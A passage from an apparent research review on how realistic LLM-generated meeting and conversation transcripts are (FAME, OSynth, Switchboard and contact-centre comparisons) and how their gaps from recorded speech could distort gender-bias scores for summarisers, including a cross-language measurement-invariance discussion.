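Six students and doctoral candidates in psychology, computer science and communication rated 30 English and 30 German meetings from FAME, plus 30 natural ones from QMSum. They also rated meetings that GPT-4o had written with a single prompt from the same kind of material. Three people rated each transcript on scales from 1 to 5 without being told where it came from. The table gives the median ratings, with the natural meetings split by source.

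| | FAME, English | FAME, German | Single prompt | AMI | ICSI | Parliamentary committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Coherence | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Consistency of speakers | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Interest | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

FAME's English meetings match the natural ones in naturalness, while the single-prompt meetings score 1.5 points lower. The raters agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it works for any number of raters.

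In the same table, the ICSI recordings, in which researchers talk about their own work, scored lower than FAME on coherence, consistency and interest, and no better than the single-prompt meetings on the first two. So readers give high marks for qualities that real meetings often lack. A summariser has to cope with people who ramble and contradict themselves, and a transcript that scores 4.5 for coherence may not test that ability very well.

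The rating procedure may also have helped FAME. Raters received all the transcripts from one source in the same week, so they never saw a synthetic and a natural meeting side by side. They had also practised on ten MIMIC transcripts, which may have shaped their idea of what a normal transcript looks like.

German scored half a point lower than English in naturalness, and its ratings varied far more, with a standard deviation of 1.37 compared with 0.12. Some of the German meetings must have seemed much less natural than others. GPT-4o may write worse German dialogue. But the team's published definition of naturalness is whether the conversation flows as it would among native English speakers, an odd standard for German, and not all the raters had to be native German speakers. Whatever the cause, a tester who found more gender mistakes in the German meetings than in the English ones couldn't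 be sure that the summariser caused the difference.

The team also asked how hard the transcripts would be to summarise. Keeping track of who said what got a difficulty rating of 2 in FAME, 3 in QMSum as a whole and 4 in AMI. A summariser will probably credit fewer remarks to the wrong person when the speakers are this easy to tell apart, so FAME may understate how common such errors are.

Another set of questions covered social behaviour, such as conflict, support and attempts to influence others. FAME's scores were within 0.2 points of QMSum's. They were within a full point of what 100 employees reported about their own meetings, which isn't very close on a five-point scale. GPT-4o had particular trouble playing the "blocker", who opposes ideas without offering alternatives. It partly avoided the role because it tends to be supportive. To test whether a summary drops a woman's proposal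 after a colleague brushes it aside, researchers need transcripts in which colleagues brush proposals aside.

### Is it the separate speakers that help?

FAME's lead over the single-prompt meetings may not come from using separate speakers, because MIMIC also has detailed profiles, a director and an editor. Kirstein and colleagues gave the single model the article, the summary, the type of meeting and the number of speakers, but none of these extras. They also prompted it repeatedly until the transcript reached about 20,000 tokens, or roughly 15,000 English words. That is more than twice FAME's average, and stretching the same article that far could easily cause repetition.

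Penzo and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by having the same model write the same kind of chat both ways. The turn-by-turn chats had more varied wording and followed instructions more closely. Still, ratings from two experts and a judge model showed that both methods could produce good chats, and that the choice of model affected quality more than the method did. But the chats were only about 15 messages long, and a model writing the whole transcript from one prompt may run into more trouble over 400 turns. For a short test meeting, a strong model with one careful prompt and an editing pass may be nearly as good as MIMIC.

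### OSynth's invented companies

The participants in FAME have no shared past. In a company, people refer to last week's decision or a delayed delivery without explaining it, and a summariser has to make sense of these references. Porada and colleagues at Otter.ai therefore used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate whole organisations for OSynth.

The software first creates a hidden record of the organisation, which lists its staff, their ways of speaking, its projects and its regular meetings. Next, it plans several weeks of events, including the decisions people make and the tasks they finish. It turns these plans into a calendar of meetings, emails and documents, and writes each one after those it depends on. Each new text draws on the relevant earlier ones, and the software adds any decision or task in it to the record. If an engineer promises on Tuesday to build a prototype, her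 manager can ask about it on Thursday. The finished dataset covers 160 organisations and 2,126 meetings, which average 16 minutes and about 2,900 words.

The dialogue is very different from MIMIC's. In one example, a head of engineering starts a meeting with "Hey. Failover." and an engineer replies that the "race condition's isolated". Neither speaker explains anything for an outsider.

Much of this style comes from a second step. First drafts by language models tend to have a clear storyline, orderly turns and a list of tasks at the end, so Claude Sonnet rewrites each draft using an excerpt from the AMI corpus as an example. It has to drop at least one topic without resolving it, let the discussion wander off topic for several turns and leave out any closing recap.

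Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then compares the new draft with an AMI excerpt of the same length, in which the speakers are also labelled "Speaker 1", "Speaker 2" and so on. It has to identify the synthetic one and explain its choice. If it is right, another Claude model, Opus 4.7, revises the draft to remove the features that gave it away. This repeats until Gemini picks the wrong text or the draft has gone through five rounds. Fillers and repetitions come later, in a separate step, and Gemini is instructed to ignore them.

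The judge has to come from another company's model family. When the team tried the loop with one Claude model in every role, the judge usually accepted the first draft, even if it still had a tidy recap and perfect turn-taking. Gemini kept flagging features that Claude had accepted. The Microsoft team's verifier may have missed problems in the same way, although checking genders is a more clear-cut task.

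In early versions of the loop, the transcripts got shorter with every round, so the team set a minimum length. The team stopped at five rounds to limit cost, but in trial runs with ten rounds, many drafts were still improving after the fifth.

Opus may delete a topic entirely when it rewrites a meeting, so the software records the participants' decisions only once the transcript is final. This keeps the record consistent with the transcript, but it means the "correct" list of decisions depends on a model's reading of the transcript rather than on the original plan. The tester can be more certain of the speakers' genders, because the software sets them when it creates the staff.

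A bias tester would still want to choose those genders. In OSynth, Claude assigns them, and the software uses them to pick voices for the audio. If Claude makes most of the engineers men and most of the office managers women, any comparison of men with women is partly a comparison of engineers with office managers. Porada and colleagues warn that the dataset may contain the model's biases in such attributes. In principle, the tester can easily fix this by assigning genders at random within each job, or by generating every meeting twice, with the genders swapped the second time.

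### A forced choice between two excerpts

The team used a two-alternative forced-choice test to find out whether people could tell OSynth's meetings from natural ones. Each rater saw two excerpts of 150 to 300 words side by side, one natural and one synthetic, and had to say which one a language model had written, with no "don't know" option.

Simpler tests show people one transcript at a time and ask them to label it real or synthetic, so the result depends on how suspicious they are. A trusting rater calls nearly everything real and misses most of the synthetic transcripts, even if she could have spotted the difference in a direct comparison. A forced choice avoids this by making her pick one transcript from each pair, and someone who can't tell them apart will be right about half the time.

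The 24 raters were transcription professionals, who know what transcripts of real speech look like. They first did three practice rounds with feedback. The team told them not to rely on jargon or project names, since people in a real recording may be playing roles and a model can produce technical vocabulary. Both excerpts had generic speaker labels and a visible word count. Each session also included two questions with an obvious answer, and the team used only sessions in which the rater got both right.

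For comparison, some pairs contained a control text by Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small and cheap model, without any refinement.

| Synthetic excerpt from | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OSynth | 213 of 378 | 56.3% |
| Unrefined control | 43 of 54 | 79.6% |

The raters' accuracy of 56.3% is slightly better than guessing. They were right 213 times out of 378. Guessing would give 189 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{378 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 9.7$, so the raters scored about 2.5 standard deviations above that average. Guessing would produce a result at least this far from 50% only 1.6% of the time. The 95% interval for the true accuracy runs from about 51% to 61%.

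This calculation treats all 378 answers as independent. If several raters judged the same pairs, a few unusually revealing excerpts could have raised the total, and the evidence that people can tell the difference would be weaker.

A simple model makes the two percentages easier to interpret. Suppose raters recognise the synthetic excerpt in a share $k$ of the pairs and guess in the rest. Their accuracy is then

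$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \quad\text{so}\quad k = 2p - 1.$$

The value of $k$ is about 13% for OSynth and about 59% for the control. On this reading, these are the shares of excerpts that raters recognized as generated. Raters who chose correctly mentioned speakers spelling out the agenda too carefully, a lack of overlapping speech and unusually clean changes of topic.

The gap between OSynth and the control is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but the refinement loop may not explain all of it, because the control came from a weaker model than the one that wrote OSynth's drafts. Claude Sonnet's drafts before refinement would have been a fairer control.

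### When raters do worse than chance

Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, instead sought realism by training models on natural transcripts. They collected public video recordings of an appeals court in Washington, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand. They then fine-tuned three open models to imitate particular judges, board members and councillors, and used them to simulate new meetings.

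Crowdworkers saw two excerpts of four turns each and had to pick the human one. They were right 45.5% of the time, which Merrill and Srivastava take as a sign that the simulations were largely indistinguishable from real talk. The results for individual models suggest otherwise, since workers were right 60% of the time when the simulation came from OpenAI's open-weight GPT model, 42% for Qwen and 36% for Llama.

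People who can't see any difference should score about 50%. If 36% isn't just luck, the workers did notice a difference between Llama's excerpts and the real ones, but took it as a sign that Llama's were real. Perhaps they expected real speech to be smoother than it is, or mistook transcription errors for a machine's mistakes. The average is then close to 50% only because high and low scores cancel out. A developer who wants to claim that transcripts are indistinguishable from real ones should therefore check the score for each model and kind of meeting, and treat a very low score as a warning too.

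This method also needs many real transcripts of the people it imitates. That's possible for public bodies, but a company that already had such recordings of its customers, and permission to use them, would have much less need for synthetic transcripts.

### Beyond short excerpts

The human test used excerpts of 150 to 300 words, which is 5 to 10% of an average OSynth meeting. Readers can tell from such a short excerpt whether the sentences sound spoken, but not whether a topic ever comes back, whether one person dominates the meeting or whether someone forgets what she said ten minutes earlier. OSynth's refinement loop mostly works on such large-scale features, including dropped topics and endings without a recap, so the human test could hardly detect whether the loop succeeded.

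Porada and colleagues ran one test on full transcripts, but with a judge model instead of people. They showed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 one transcript at a time, 50 from AMI and 50 from OSynth, and asked whether each was real or synthetic. It labelled all the AMI meetings correctly but identified only 9 of the OSynth meetings as synthetic, an overall accuracy of 59%. The team points out that the model labelled 91 of the 100 transcripts real, so its low detection rate is weak evidence that the synthetic transcripts are realistic.

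The probe may even suggest the opposite, because all nine transcripts that GPT-5.4 called synthetic were synthetic. Nine transcripts picked at random would all be synthetic about once in 760 attempts. So the model could tell some of the meetings apart, and its strong tendency to answer "real" may have hidden more of this ability. A forced choice between full transcripts would have dealt with that tendency and might well have given a higher score than the 56.3% for short excerpts.

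The natural excerpts in the human test came from AMI, which is mostly role-play, and NOTSOFAR-1, a set of recorded office meetings. The refinement loop had also revised the drafts to resemble AMI, although the team kept the excerpts for Gemini's comparisons separate. The raters' scores therefore show how well OSynth passes for AMI and similar recordings, and are weaker evidence about other conversations, such as sales calls or hospital handovers.

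### Realism in other languages

OSynth's software accepts any target language, and the team used it to generate organisations in German, Spanish, French, Portuguese and Korean. The team left these out of the release because the human test covered only English, so it couldn't make the same claim about realism for the other languages. It plans to publish them after testing them too.

FAME's German ratings show that that was the right decision for anyone who wants to compare languages. Very unequal scores on a realism test would be a clear warning that the comparison may be unfair, though equal scores wouldn't guarantee a fair one.

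Extending the test to another language requires translated instructions, raters who know what transcripts in that language look like, and natural meetings to compare with the synthetic ones. The refinement loop also uses natural meetings as examples to guide the rewriting. Where no public corpus exists, a developer could record a few hours of meetings with consent, which would be enough for a test with short excerpts.

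### Why realistic transcripts can still give the wrong score

A summariser may behave very differently on two transcripts that a reader can't tell apart. In an invented example, colleagues refer to one another as "he" or "she" once every 300 words in natural meetings and once every 900 words in synthetic ones. Many 200-word excerpts of either kind would contain no such pronoun, so raters would be unlikely to notice the difference. But over a meeting of 2,900 words, the summariser would get about ten clues to people's genders in the natural version and three in the synthetic one. It would have to guess more often in the synthetic meetings, so the test would exaggerate the problem.

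OSynth's raters couldn't judge the names either, because the team had replaced them with generic labels. This was sensible, since an unusual name could have revealed whether a transcript was generated, but a bias test needs the names.

Raters may also recognise a transcript as synthetic from a harmless detail, such as an agenda that someone reads out too carefully, even when the summariser makes the same gender mistakes on it as it would on a recording.

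Developers set some of the features that affect the score. Kirstein and colleagues chose a 25% chance of an interruption per scene because it seemed realistic without overwhelming the meeting. OSynth's refiner must include at least one place where people talk past each other and make at least one speaker's role unclear. These features make it harder to work out who said what, so a summariser will probably misattribute more remarks if a developer raises the settings. The error rate therefore depends on the developer's choices as well as on the summariser, and readers may find the transcripts convincing at several different settings.

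Porada and colleagues say they don't expect their figures to carry over to natural recordings, and they checked only eight AMI meetings. Their realism test better supports a modest claim: if a summariser calls a woman "he" in a transcript that experienced transcribers can barely tell from a real one, a developer can't easily blame the error on strange input. To estimate how often such errors happen, the developer needs to know how natural and synthetic meetings differ in the features that cause them.

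## Comparisons of generated and recorded conversation

Several teams have counted features such as fillers, emotion words and signs of disagreement in both generated and human conversations, and found many systematic differences between the two. Most studied conversations between two people, such as telephone calls and counselling sessions, so their results are only indirect evidence about meetings.

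### Telephone calls and contact centres

The most detailed comparison uses Switchboard, a corpus of about 2,500 American telephone calls in which strangers discussed an assigned topic. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025) took 200 of these calls and had language models write a counterpart to each, with the same topic and speakers of the same gender, age and education. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote two full sets of counterparts, one turn at a time. Two smaller open models, Vicuna and Wayfarer, couldn't follow the turn-by-turn procedure, so each wrote one set, generating each conversation all at once.

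| Corpus | Words per turn | Similarity of successive turns | "Uh-huh" per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 14.0 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4, first prompt | 52.7 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, second prompt | 56.4 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Claude, first prompt | 83.6 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Claude, second prompt | 78.3 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Vicuna | 16.7 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Wayfarer | 19.1 | 0.62 | 0.00 |

GPT-4 and Claude wrote turns about four to six times as long as the recorded ones, a difference of five to eight standard deviations. (By a common rule of thumb, 0.8 is a large effect.) Their speakers also stayed much closer in meaning to what the other person had just said and, unlike the speakers in Switchboard, drew closer still as the conversation went on.

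Vicuna and Wayfarer came closest to the recorded calls on both measures, although they are the weaker models. Writing the whole conversation at once may have helped them, since a model asked for a single turn tends to write a short, complete speech. If so, writing turn by turn may make the result less like talk, even though it helped most of the models that Penzo and colleagues tested to follow instructions. All four models in the Switchboard study are now several generations old.

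*Why Synthetic Isn't Real Yet* (Devanatha, Nathan and Kumar, 2025) compares generated transcripts with recorded contact-centre calls in English, Spanish, French and Canadian French. The team, from the contact-centre software company Observe.AI, used 50 recorded calls per language. They gave GPT-4.1-mini a summary of each call, the order of its topics and a quality-control form, and had it write a matching transcript. They tried five methods. The simplest asked for fillers, pauses and speech-recognition errors in the prompt. Another added such noise to individual turns of the finished transcript, at rates taken from real calls.

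Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labelled the recorded and generated transcripts for 17 features, such as the tone of each turn and the coherence of the whole call. Two people with a background in linguistics checked a sample of the English labels and agreed well with the model (kappa of 0.6 to 0.8). Nobody reports a similar check for the other languages.

| Feature | Recorded calls | Generated calls |
|---|---|---|
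| Turns with an "interactional disfluency" | 15–30% | 1–6% |
| Turns in formal language | 15–20% | 40–50% |
| Turns with a positive tone | 5–6% | 15–25% |
| Agents' turns that show little initiative | 20–30% | 4–15% |
| Calls with a very coherent flow | 50–60% | Nearly 90% |

Disfluencies are small disruptions in speech. The "interactional" disfluencies in the table are separate from fillers and self-corrections and seem to be disruptions between speakers, such as interruptions. These interactional disfluencies stayed rare with every method, including those that deliberately added noise.

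### Counts, distances and classifiers

Counting a feature is the simplest way to compare two corpora, but the result depends on the unit. Switchboard has about seven times as many "uh-huhs" per 100 words as Claude's second set. Because Claude's turns are so long, the rates per turn are close, at roughly one in every seven turns in Switchboard and one in every nine in Claude's set. Neither count shows how speakers use the word. In recorded calls, a listener often says only "uh-huh", while the models tended to put it at the start of a long reply.

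When a feature has several categories, such as types of question, researchers often measure the distance between the two sets of percentages. Devanatha and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With $P$ for the shares in one corpus, $Q$ for those in the other and $M$ for the average of the two, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac12 \sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}.$$

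The Jensen-Shannon divergence (base 2) between two corpora is 0 when their category shares are identical and 1 when they have no category in common. Small values can hide large differences in rare features. If 20% of natural turns and 4% of synthetic turns contain an interruption, the divergence is only about 0.05, even though interruptions are five times as common in the natural turns.

Adding noise turn by turn, rather than asking for it in the prompt, reduced the divergence for disfluencies from 0.126 to 0.075 in English and from 0.099 to 0.028 in Spanish.

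Devanatha and colleagues also ran significance tests and treated a p-value above 0.05 as evidence that real and synthetic calls were alike. That is risky, because a p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap. With the simplest method in English, question types differed significantly at a divergence of 0.008, while the customers' emotional course through the call did not differ significantly at 0.206. The team had many turns to test for question types, but only one emotional course per call. The same problem affects the comparison of models. By this test, GPT-4o matched the English calls on nine of the 17 features, compared with three for GPT-4.1-mini, but eight of those nine have only one value per call. Disfluencies, question types and the agents' initiative still differed significantly with every model tested.

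A third tool is a classifier, a program trained to tell the two kinds of text apart and then tested on conversations it hasn't seen. Accuracy of about 50% on an equal mix means the classifier found no usable difference. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, trained one on measures of sentence structure, such as how deeply clauses are nested, and it recognised with 96% accuracy the dialogues that involved a language model. But the human conversations were spoken and the others were typed chats between a person and a chatbot, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell speech from typing.

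Like a human rater, a classifier may also go by a harmless detail, such as the spelling of "okay".

### When averages match and extremes don't

Most comparisons report averages, but a summariser may fail only in unusual meetings. Suppose a developer counts interruptions in ten natural and ten synthetic meetings:

| | Meetings with 1 interruption | With 4 | With 16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
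| Natural | 8 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Synthetic | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 |

If the summariser loses people's remarks only when a meeting has more than ten interruptions, it fails in two of the natural meetings and none of the synthetic ones, a difference that can't be seen in the averages.

Vicuna's conversations match Switchboard's average similarity between turns exactly, but they vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.16 compared with 0.21. For GPT-4 and Claude, the standard deviation is between 0.05 and 0.08. Speakers' turns are much more alike in some recorded conversations than in others, while the similarity is about the same in nearly all the conversations that GPT-4 and Claude wrote.

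Sandler, Choung and colleagues (2024), in *A Linguistic Comparison between Human and ChatGPT-Generated Conversations*, found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They had two copies of ChatGPT-3.5 imitate 19,500 typed dialogues about emotional experiences, and a program sorted the words into 118 categories. On average, positive and negative emotion words were each about as common in ChatGPT's dialogues as in the human ones, but the amount of variation between dialogues differed in all 118 categories. Length explains some of this difference. The human dialogues averaged 58 words and ChatGPT's 300, and a percentage based on 58 words fluctuates about 2.3 times as much as one based on 300 ($\sqrt{300/58} \approx 2.3$), even if the writers are otherwise alike.

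Variation can also be missing within a single generated conversation. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play 240 people seeking support from a chatbot and compared them with clients in transcripts of real counselling sessions. The two groups' words were about equally intense on average, but the real clients' emotions varied far more from turn to turn. The rank-biserial correlation was 0.92, which means that in a randomly chosen pair of one real and one synthetic conversation, the real one is more volatile about 96% of the time.

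The swings may be somewhat exaggerated, because the synthetic turns were longer and an average over more words varies less. An effect of 0.92 is probably too large to be explained by turn length alone, especially with a model from 2026.

### Fillers, repairs and turn length

Differences in form between generated and recorded conversation are the easiest to see in a transcript, and developers have worked hardest on them. They have nearly solved the problem of fillers. In *DUPLEXGEN*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a model to rewrite written dialogues between users and an AI assistant in a spoken style. Fillers made up 3.5% of the users' words, close to the 3.9% in Switchboard. Repetitions such as "I, I use it" made up only 0.4%, compared with 1.4% in Switchboard, a shortfall that a developer who counted only fillers would have missed. The team accepted it because their project was about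 turn-taking, and too many disfluencies could have been a distraction.

Generated turns can also be shorter than recorded ones. In *TurnTurk-GPT*, Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) compared 1,625 synthetic Turkish dialogues with six recorded video calls. The synthetic turns averaged 8.7 words and the recorded ones 26.9, the reverse of the English pattern. Part of the difference comes from how the team counted turns, because they let a recorded turn continue when the listener only put in an "mm-hm". But the synthetic turns were also short, complete sentences, while the people on the calls paused in the middle, corrected themselves and carried on. No single correction for turn length could therefore work for every language and prompt.

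Bayrak and colleagues also showed that the gap affects model performance. They trained a model to predict when a speaker has finished and measured its average precision on the recorded calls, where guessing scores 0.037. Training only on synthetic dialogues gave 0.082, training on other recorded calls gave 0.116, and training on one and then the other gave 0.148. The experiment used synthetic dialogues to train a model of turn-taking, not to test summaries.

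The ways a transcript's form could affect a bias score are inferred. One involves speakers who hesitate a lot, perhaps because they are using a second language or have a stammer. If a summariser tends to skip messy remarks, it will skip theirs more often, and a test in which everyone speaks cleanly can't reveal this. Adding fillers evenly across all the speakers doesn't help much, because the unfairness arises from the difference between them. A developer would have to give some speakers more disfluencies than others, then compare how much of what each said reaches the summary.

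Speech recognition errors can also cause gender mistakes in summaries. If a recogniser transcribes "she" as "he", the summariser has no way to avoid the mistake. Self-corrections, such as "she, sorry, he sent it on Monday", may cause gender mistakes too. The generated contact-centre transcripts contained plausible extra words, but very few missing or substituted ones. A test on transcripts without recognition errors and self-corrections will probably overstate the summariser's accuracy.

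Turn length affects how hard it is to keep track of who said what. A 2,900-word conversation has about 210 turns at Switchboard's average turn length and 35 at the average in Claude's first set. With fewer changes of speaker, the summariser has far fewer chances to credit a remark to the wrong person, and a developer has far fewer cases for checking whether this happens to some people more than others.

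### Listening, interrupting and holding the floor

In recorded calls, people constantly signal that they are following or ready to move on. In Switchboard, "okay" or "all right" appears in 94% of the openings and 83% of the closings. The generated calls almost never contain either phrase in their openings or closings. When the models were prompted to use "oh", "okay" and "uh-huh", GPT-4 and Claude used "oh" more often than people do, but "okay" stayed rare.

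These words matter because a summariser has to interpret them. "Okay" can mean that the listener agrees to a task or only that they heard. If women or junior staff say it more often as listeners, a summariser that reads it as consent will assign them work they never accepted. This too is an inference, but developers could test it with a counterfactual pair of transcripts, provided the transcripts contain such words.

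Devanatha and colleagues read their transcripts and found frequent interruptions and changes of topic in the recorded calls but hardly any in the generated ones. The generated agents were also too helpful. About 40% of a real agent's turns offer no solution, because the agent is mostly listening, while the generated agents usually proposed a solution or explained a procedure.

If a summariser often leaves out a point when someone interrupts the speaker, and colleagues at a company interrupt women more than men, the summaries will leave out more of the women's points. A test whose transcripts contain no interruptions cannot find this fault, however many transcripts it includes. None of the comparisons of generated and recorded talk tested whether bias goes undetected in this way, so it remains an inference.

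The damage may also depend on the language. In Turkish, the verb usually comes last, and its endings show the tense, the person and whether the sentence is a question. When Bayrak and colleagues cut the last word of each turn to its first four letters, their best model's score fell by 44%, compared with 2% when they did the same to a word in the middle of the sentence. If a colleague interrupts a Turkish speaker before the verb, a summariser may therefore have less to work with than if the speaker were using English.

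Developers who add interruptions have to decide how many. Kim and colleagues asked 248 people to mark where an AI assistant should listen, make an encouraging noise or take over. People wanted it to take over more often in negotiation, persuasion and social chat than in teaching, planning and interviews. The study measured preferences about assistants, not how often people interrupt each other, but it suggests that one interruption rate won't suit every kind of meeting.

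Participants in meetings also compete to speak, and two-person calls reveal little about this. Simulated groups often leave this competition out. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight models run chatrooms in which the characters spoke in rotation. Nobody in such a group can dominate or stay silent, so a summariser that underrepresents quiet people would pass a test built this way.

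### Agreement, emotion and tidy stories

Characters in generated conversations agree with each other far too much. With the first prompt, GPT-4's speakers began 24% of their turns with "absolutely" and used "I couldn't agree more" in another 7.5%. Some ended a call with a stranger by making an appointment to talk again.

Bian and colleagues also found that the models in their chatrooms used fewer words of disagreement and negation than people did, and had a more positive tone. Tests with one small Llama model suggest that the tone becomes even more positive as the group grows beyond five. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's reasoning model came closer to human tone than the other models. The human conversations were typed chats between pairs of paid strangers, who have little reason to quarrel, so the difference between generated conversation and a tense budget meeting is probably larger. They report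 very small p-values for most of these differences, but with almost 180,000 generated messages, even trivial differences would be statistically significant.

If a transcript contains no conflict, a tester can't check how a summariser describes it. A summariser might call a woman's objection "emotional" and the same objection from a man "firm", or might leave hers out, making the meeting sound more harmonious. Flat emotion has a similar effect, since the summariser rarely has to choose a word for someone's anger. These effects on bias testing are inferred.

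Generated conversations also tend to stay on topic. Topics from the first few messages dominated the models' chatrooms for longer than they did the human chats. Focused conversations are easy to summarise, which can hide a summariser's bias as well as its errors. If a summariser omits 1% of men's decisions and 2% of women's in easy meetings, and 10% and 20% in chaotic ones, the ratio is the same, but the gap is one percentage point in the easy meetings and ten in the chaotic ones. By the usual statistical conventions, detecting the smaller gap takes more than ten times as many cases.

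Models also choose unrepresentative characters. When Bian and colleagues let them invent people for the chatrooms, 27% to 62% of the characters were professionals, compared with about 10% of the world's workers. Manual and farm workers were almost absent. Kotek and colleagues found that models tend to guess a person's gender from stereotypes about the job, which suggests that a cast full of engineers and doctors would produce many wrong guesses of "he" and few of "she". Developers can avoid this by choosing the jobs themselves, as the Microsoft team did when it wrote its scenarios.

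### Clues to a speaker's gender

Of the ways that using generated conversations could affect a misgendering score, the best supported is that they reveal a speaker's sex less often than recorded ones do. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to infer personal details from each mental-health conversation. It found evidence of the client's sex in 25% of the generated conversations and 86% of the recorded ones. It found about nine details per conversation in both sets, so comparing only the total amount of personal information would not have shown the difference.

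The gap may be smaller than it looks. The counselling corpus doesn't record the clients' sex, so we can't tell how many of GPT-5.4's inferences about it were correct. Claude's prompt for the synthetic clients also included an instruction to treat personal information as private, which may have widened the gap. But a single sentence in a bias-test developer's prompt may have a similar effect.

To see what such a gap could do, take again the two invented summariser versions from the opening section (A errs on 20% of speakers whose gender is unclear and 1% of the others, B on 10% and 3%). With the shares of clues that Wang and colleagues measured, the overall error rates would be:

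| | Synthetic, 25% with clues | Recorded, 86% with clues |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 15.2% | 3.7% |
| Version B | 8.2% | 4.0% |

B seems to make about half as many errors as A on synthetic transcripts, but A is slightly better on recorded ones. This time the shares are real, and they differ enough to reverse the ranking.

Researchers have shown each step of this route separately. Wang and colleagues showed that synthetic conversations can contain far fewer clues, and Kotek and colleagues showed that models add a gender more often when a text doesn't specify one. No experiment has yet varied the number of clues in a meeting transcript and measured the misgendering in its summary.

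### Languages without a comparison

These studies compare generated dialogue with recorded speech only in English, Spanish, French and Turkish. The Turkish comparison covers little more than the length and shape of turns.

Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Real or Robotic?*, add Chinese and Russian, but for a different task. They took typed conversations with chatbots, showed a model a person's first message and the chatbot's reply, and had it write the person's next message. They then checked whether features such as length, tone and politeness rose and fell with those of the real message. Across 10,000 conversations per language, three models and ten measures, the resemblance was weak in all three languages and followed a similar pattern. This may be largely because the next message is hard to predict. The team also had people do the task, in English only, and these people did no better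 than the models except in sentence structure and in judging when a conversation would end.

The gap between generated and recorded conversation may differ by language. In the contact-centre study, the divergence for overall readability was between 0.03 and 0.11 in English, depending on the method, but between 0.46 and 0.58 in Canadian French. The generator may write less natural Canadian French, the speech recogniser may have produced messier transcripts of the real calls, or Claude may have labelled them less reliably. Any of these would make bias scores in the two languages hard to compare, as with FAME's German meetings.

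Devanatha and colleagues also found that prompts tuned on synthetic calls worked less well on real calls than prompts tuned on real ones. The prompts were for a model that answers questions such as whether the agent verified the customer's name. On real calls, the prompts tuned on real data had an average macro-F1 score of 0.664, where 1 is perfect, and those tuned on the best synthetic data averaged 0.598. The difference was considerably larger outside English. The gaps between real and synthetic calls can therefore together affect a result, but the experiment doesn't show which gap was responsible or whether a bias score would change as much.

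More comparisons are feasible because the recordings exist. Wang, Chen and colleagues used BTSJ, a corpus of everyday Japanese conversation, and MUNDEX, in which German speakers explain a board game to each other. Their English material includes CANDOR, a large collection of conversations between strangers. The transcripts in these corpora mark pauses, stutters and listeners' responses, which generated dialogue tends to lack. Bayrak and colleagues have also released their Turkish calls. The Chinese recordings in AliMeeting and the Czech ones in ELITR would match meeting transcripts more closely than any of these.

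## Whether one scenario tests the same thing in every language

The same scenario can be a demanding test of misgendering in one language and hardly test it in another. Russian speakers show their gender nearly every time they say what they did yesterday, while Finnish grammar never requires speakers to show theirs. A developer could therefore be unable to compare languages even if the generated meetings sounded exactly like recorded ones.

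### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance is the condition that equal bias yields equal scores in every language tested. With $S$ for the score, $B$ for the summariser's true bias and $L$ for the language, it requires that

$$P(S = s \mid B = b, L = \ell) = P(S = s \mid B = b)$$

for every score $s$, level of bias $b$ and language $\ell$. Once we know how biased the summariser is, knowing the language should tell us nothing more about its likely score.

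Without this condition, a gap between two languages may come from the test rather than the summariser, as in the earlier example of Turkish and its single pronoun. Comparisons of two versions within one language, like those Sitaram and colleagues made, don't depend on it.

Measurement invariance comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational tests, where researchers check each question separately. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 open language models the same maths problems in 11 languages and the same exam questions in seven. In the simplest model they used, the probability that language model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

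$$P(X_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - b_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $b_j$ the question's difficulty. All questions may be harder in Swahili than in English, and the analysis allows for that. Invariance fails when a particular question becomes harder or easier relative to the rest.

On average, 48% of the maths problems and 32% of the exam questions differed significantly in difficulty between English and another language. For Swahili, the figures were 63% and 69%. Among the questions that differed, the probability of a correct answer changed by about 38 percentage points. The difficulty of science questions was more stable than that of questions on subjects such as business and the humanities. Scenarios about how colleagues treat each other depend even more on culture, so I would expect them to be less consistent across languages, though these experiments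 didn't include any.

The same check on a bias test requires many summarisers, because researchers estimate a question's difficulty from how many systems fail it. A developer testing a single product therefore can't run the check.

### Two sentences in four languages

Suppose a scenario includes a project manager called Sasha, whose gender is never stated. During the meeting, Sasha says "I finished the report" and "I am ready". Where a language has masculine and feminine forms, the table gives the masculine one first.

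| | "I finished the report" | "I am ready" | Sentences that reveal gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | I finished the report | I am ready | Neither |
| Russian | Ya zakonchil / zakonchila otchyot | Ya gotov / gotova | Both |
| Spanish | Terminé el informe | Estoy listo / lista | The second |
| Finnish | Sain raportin valmiiksi | Olen valmis | Neither |

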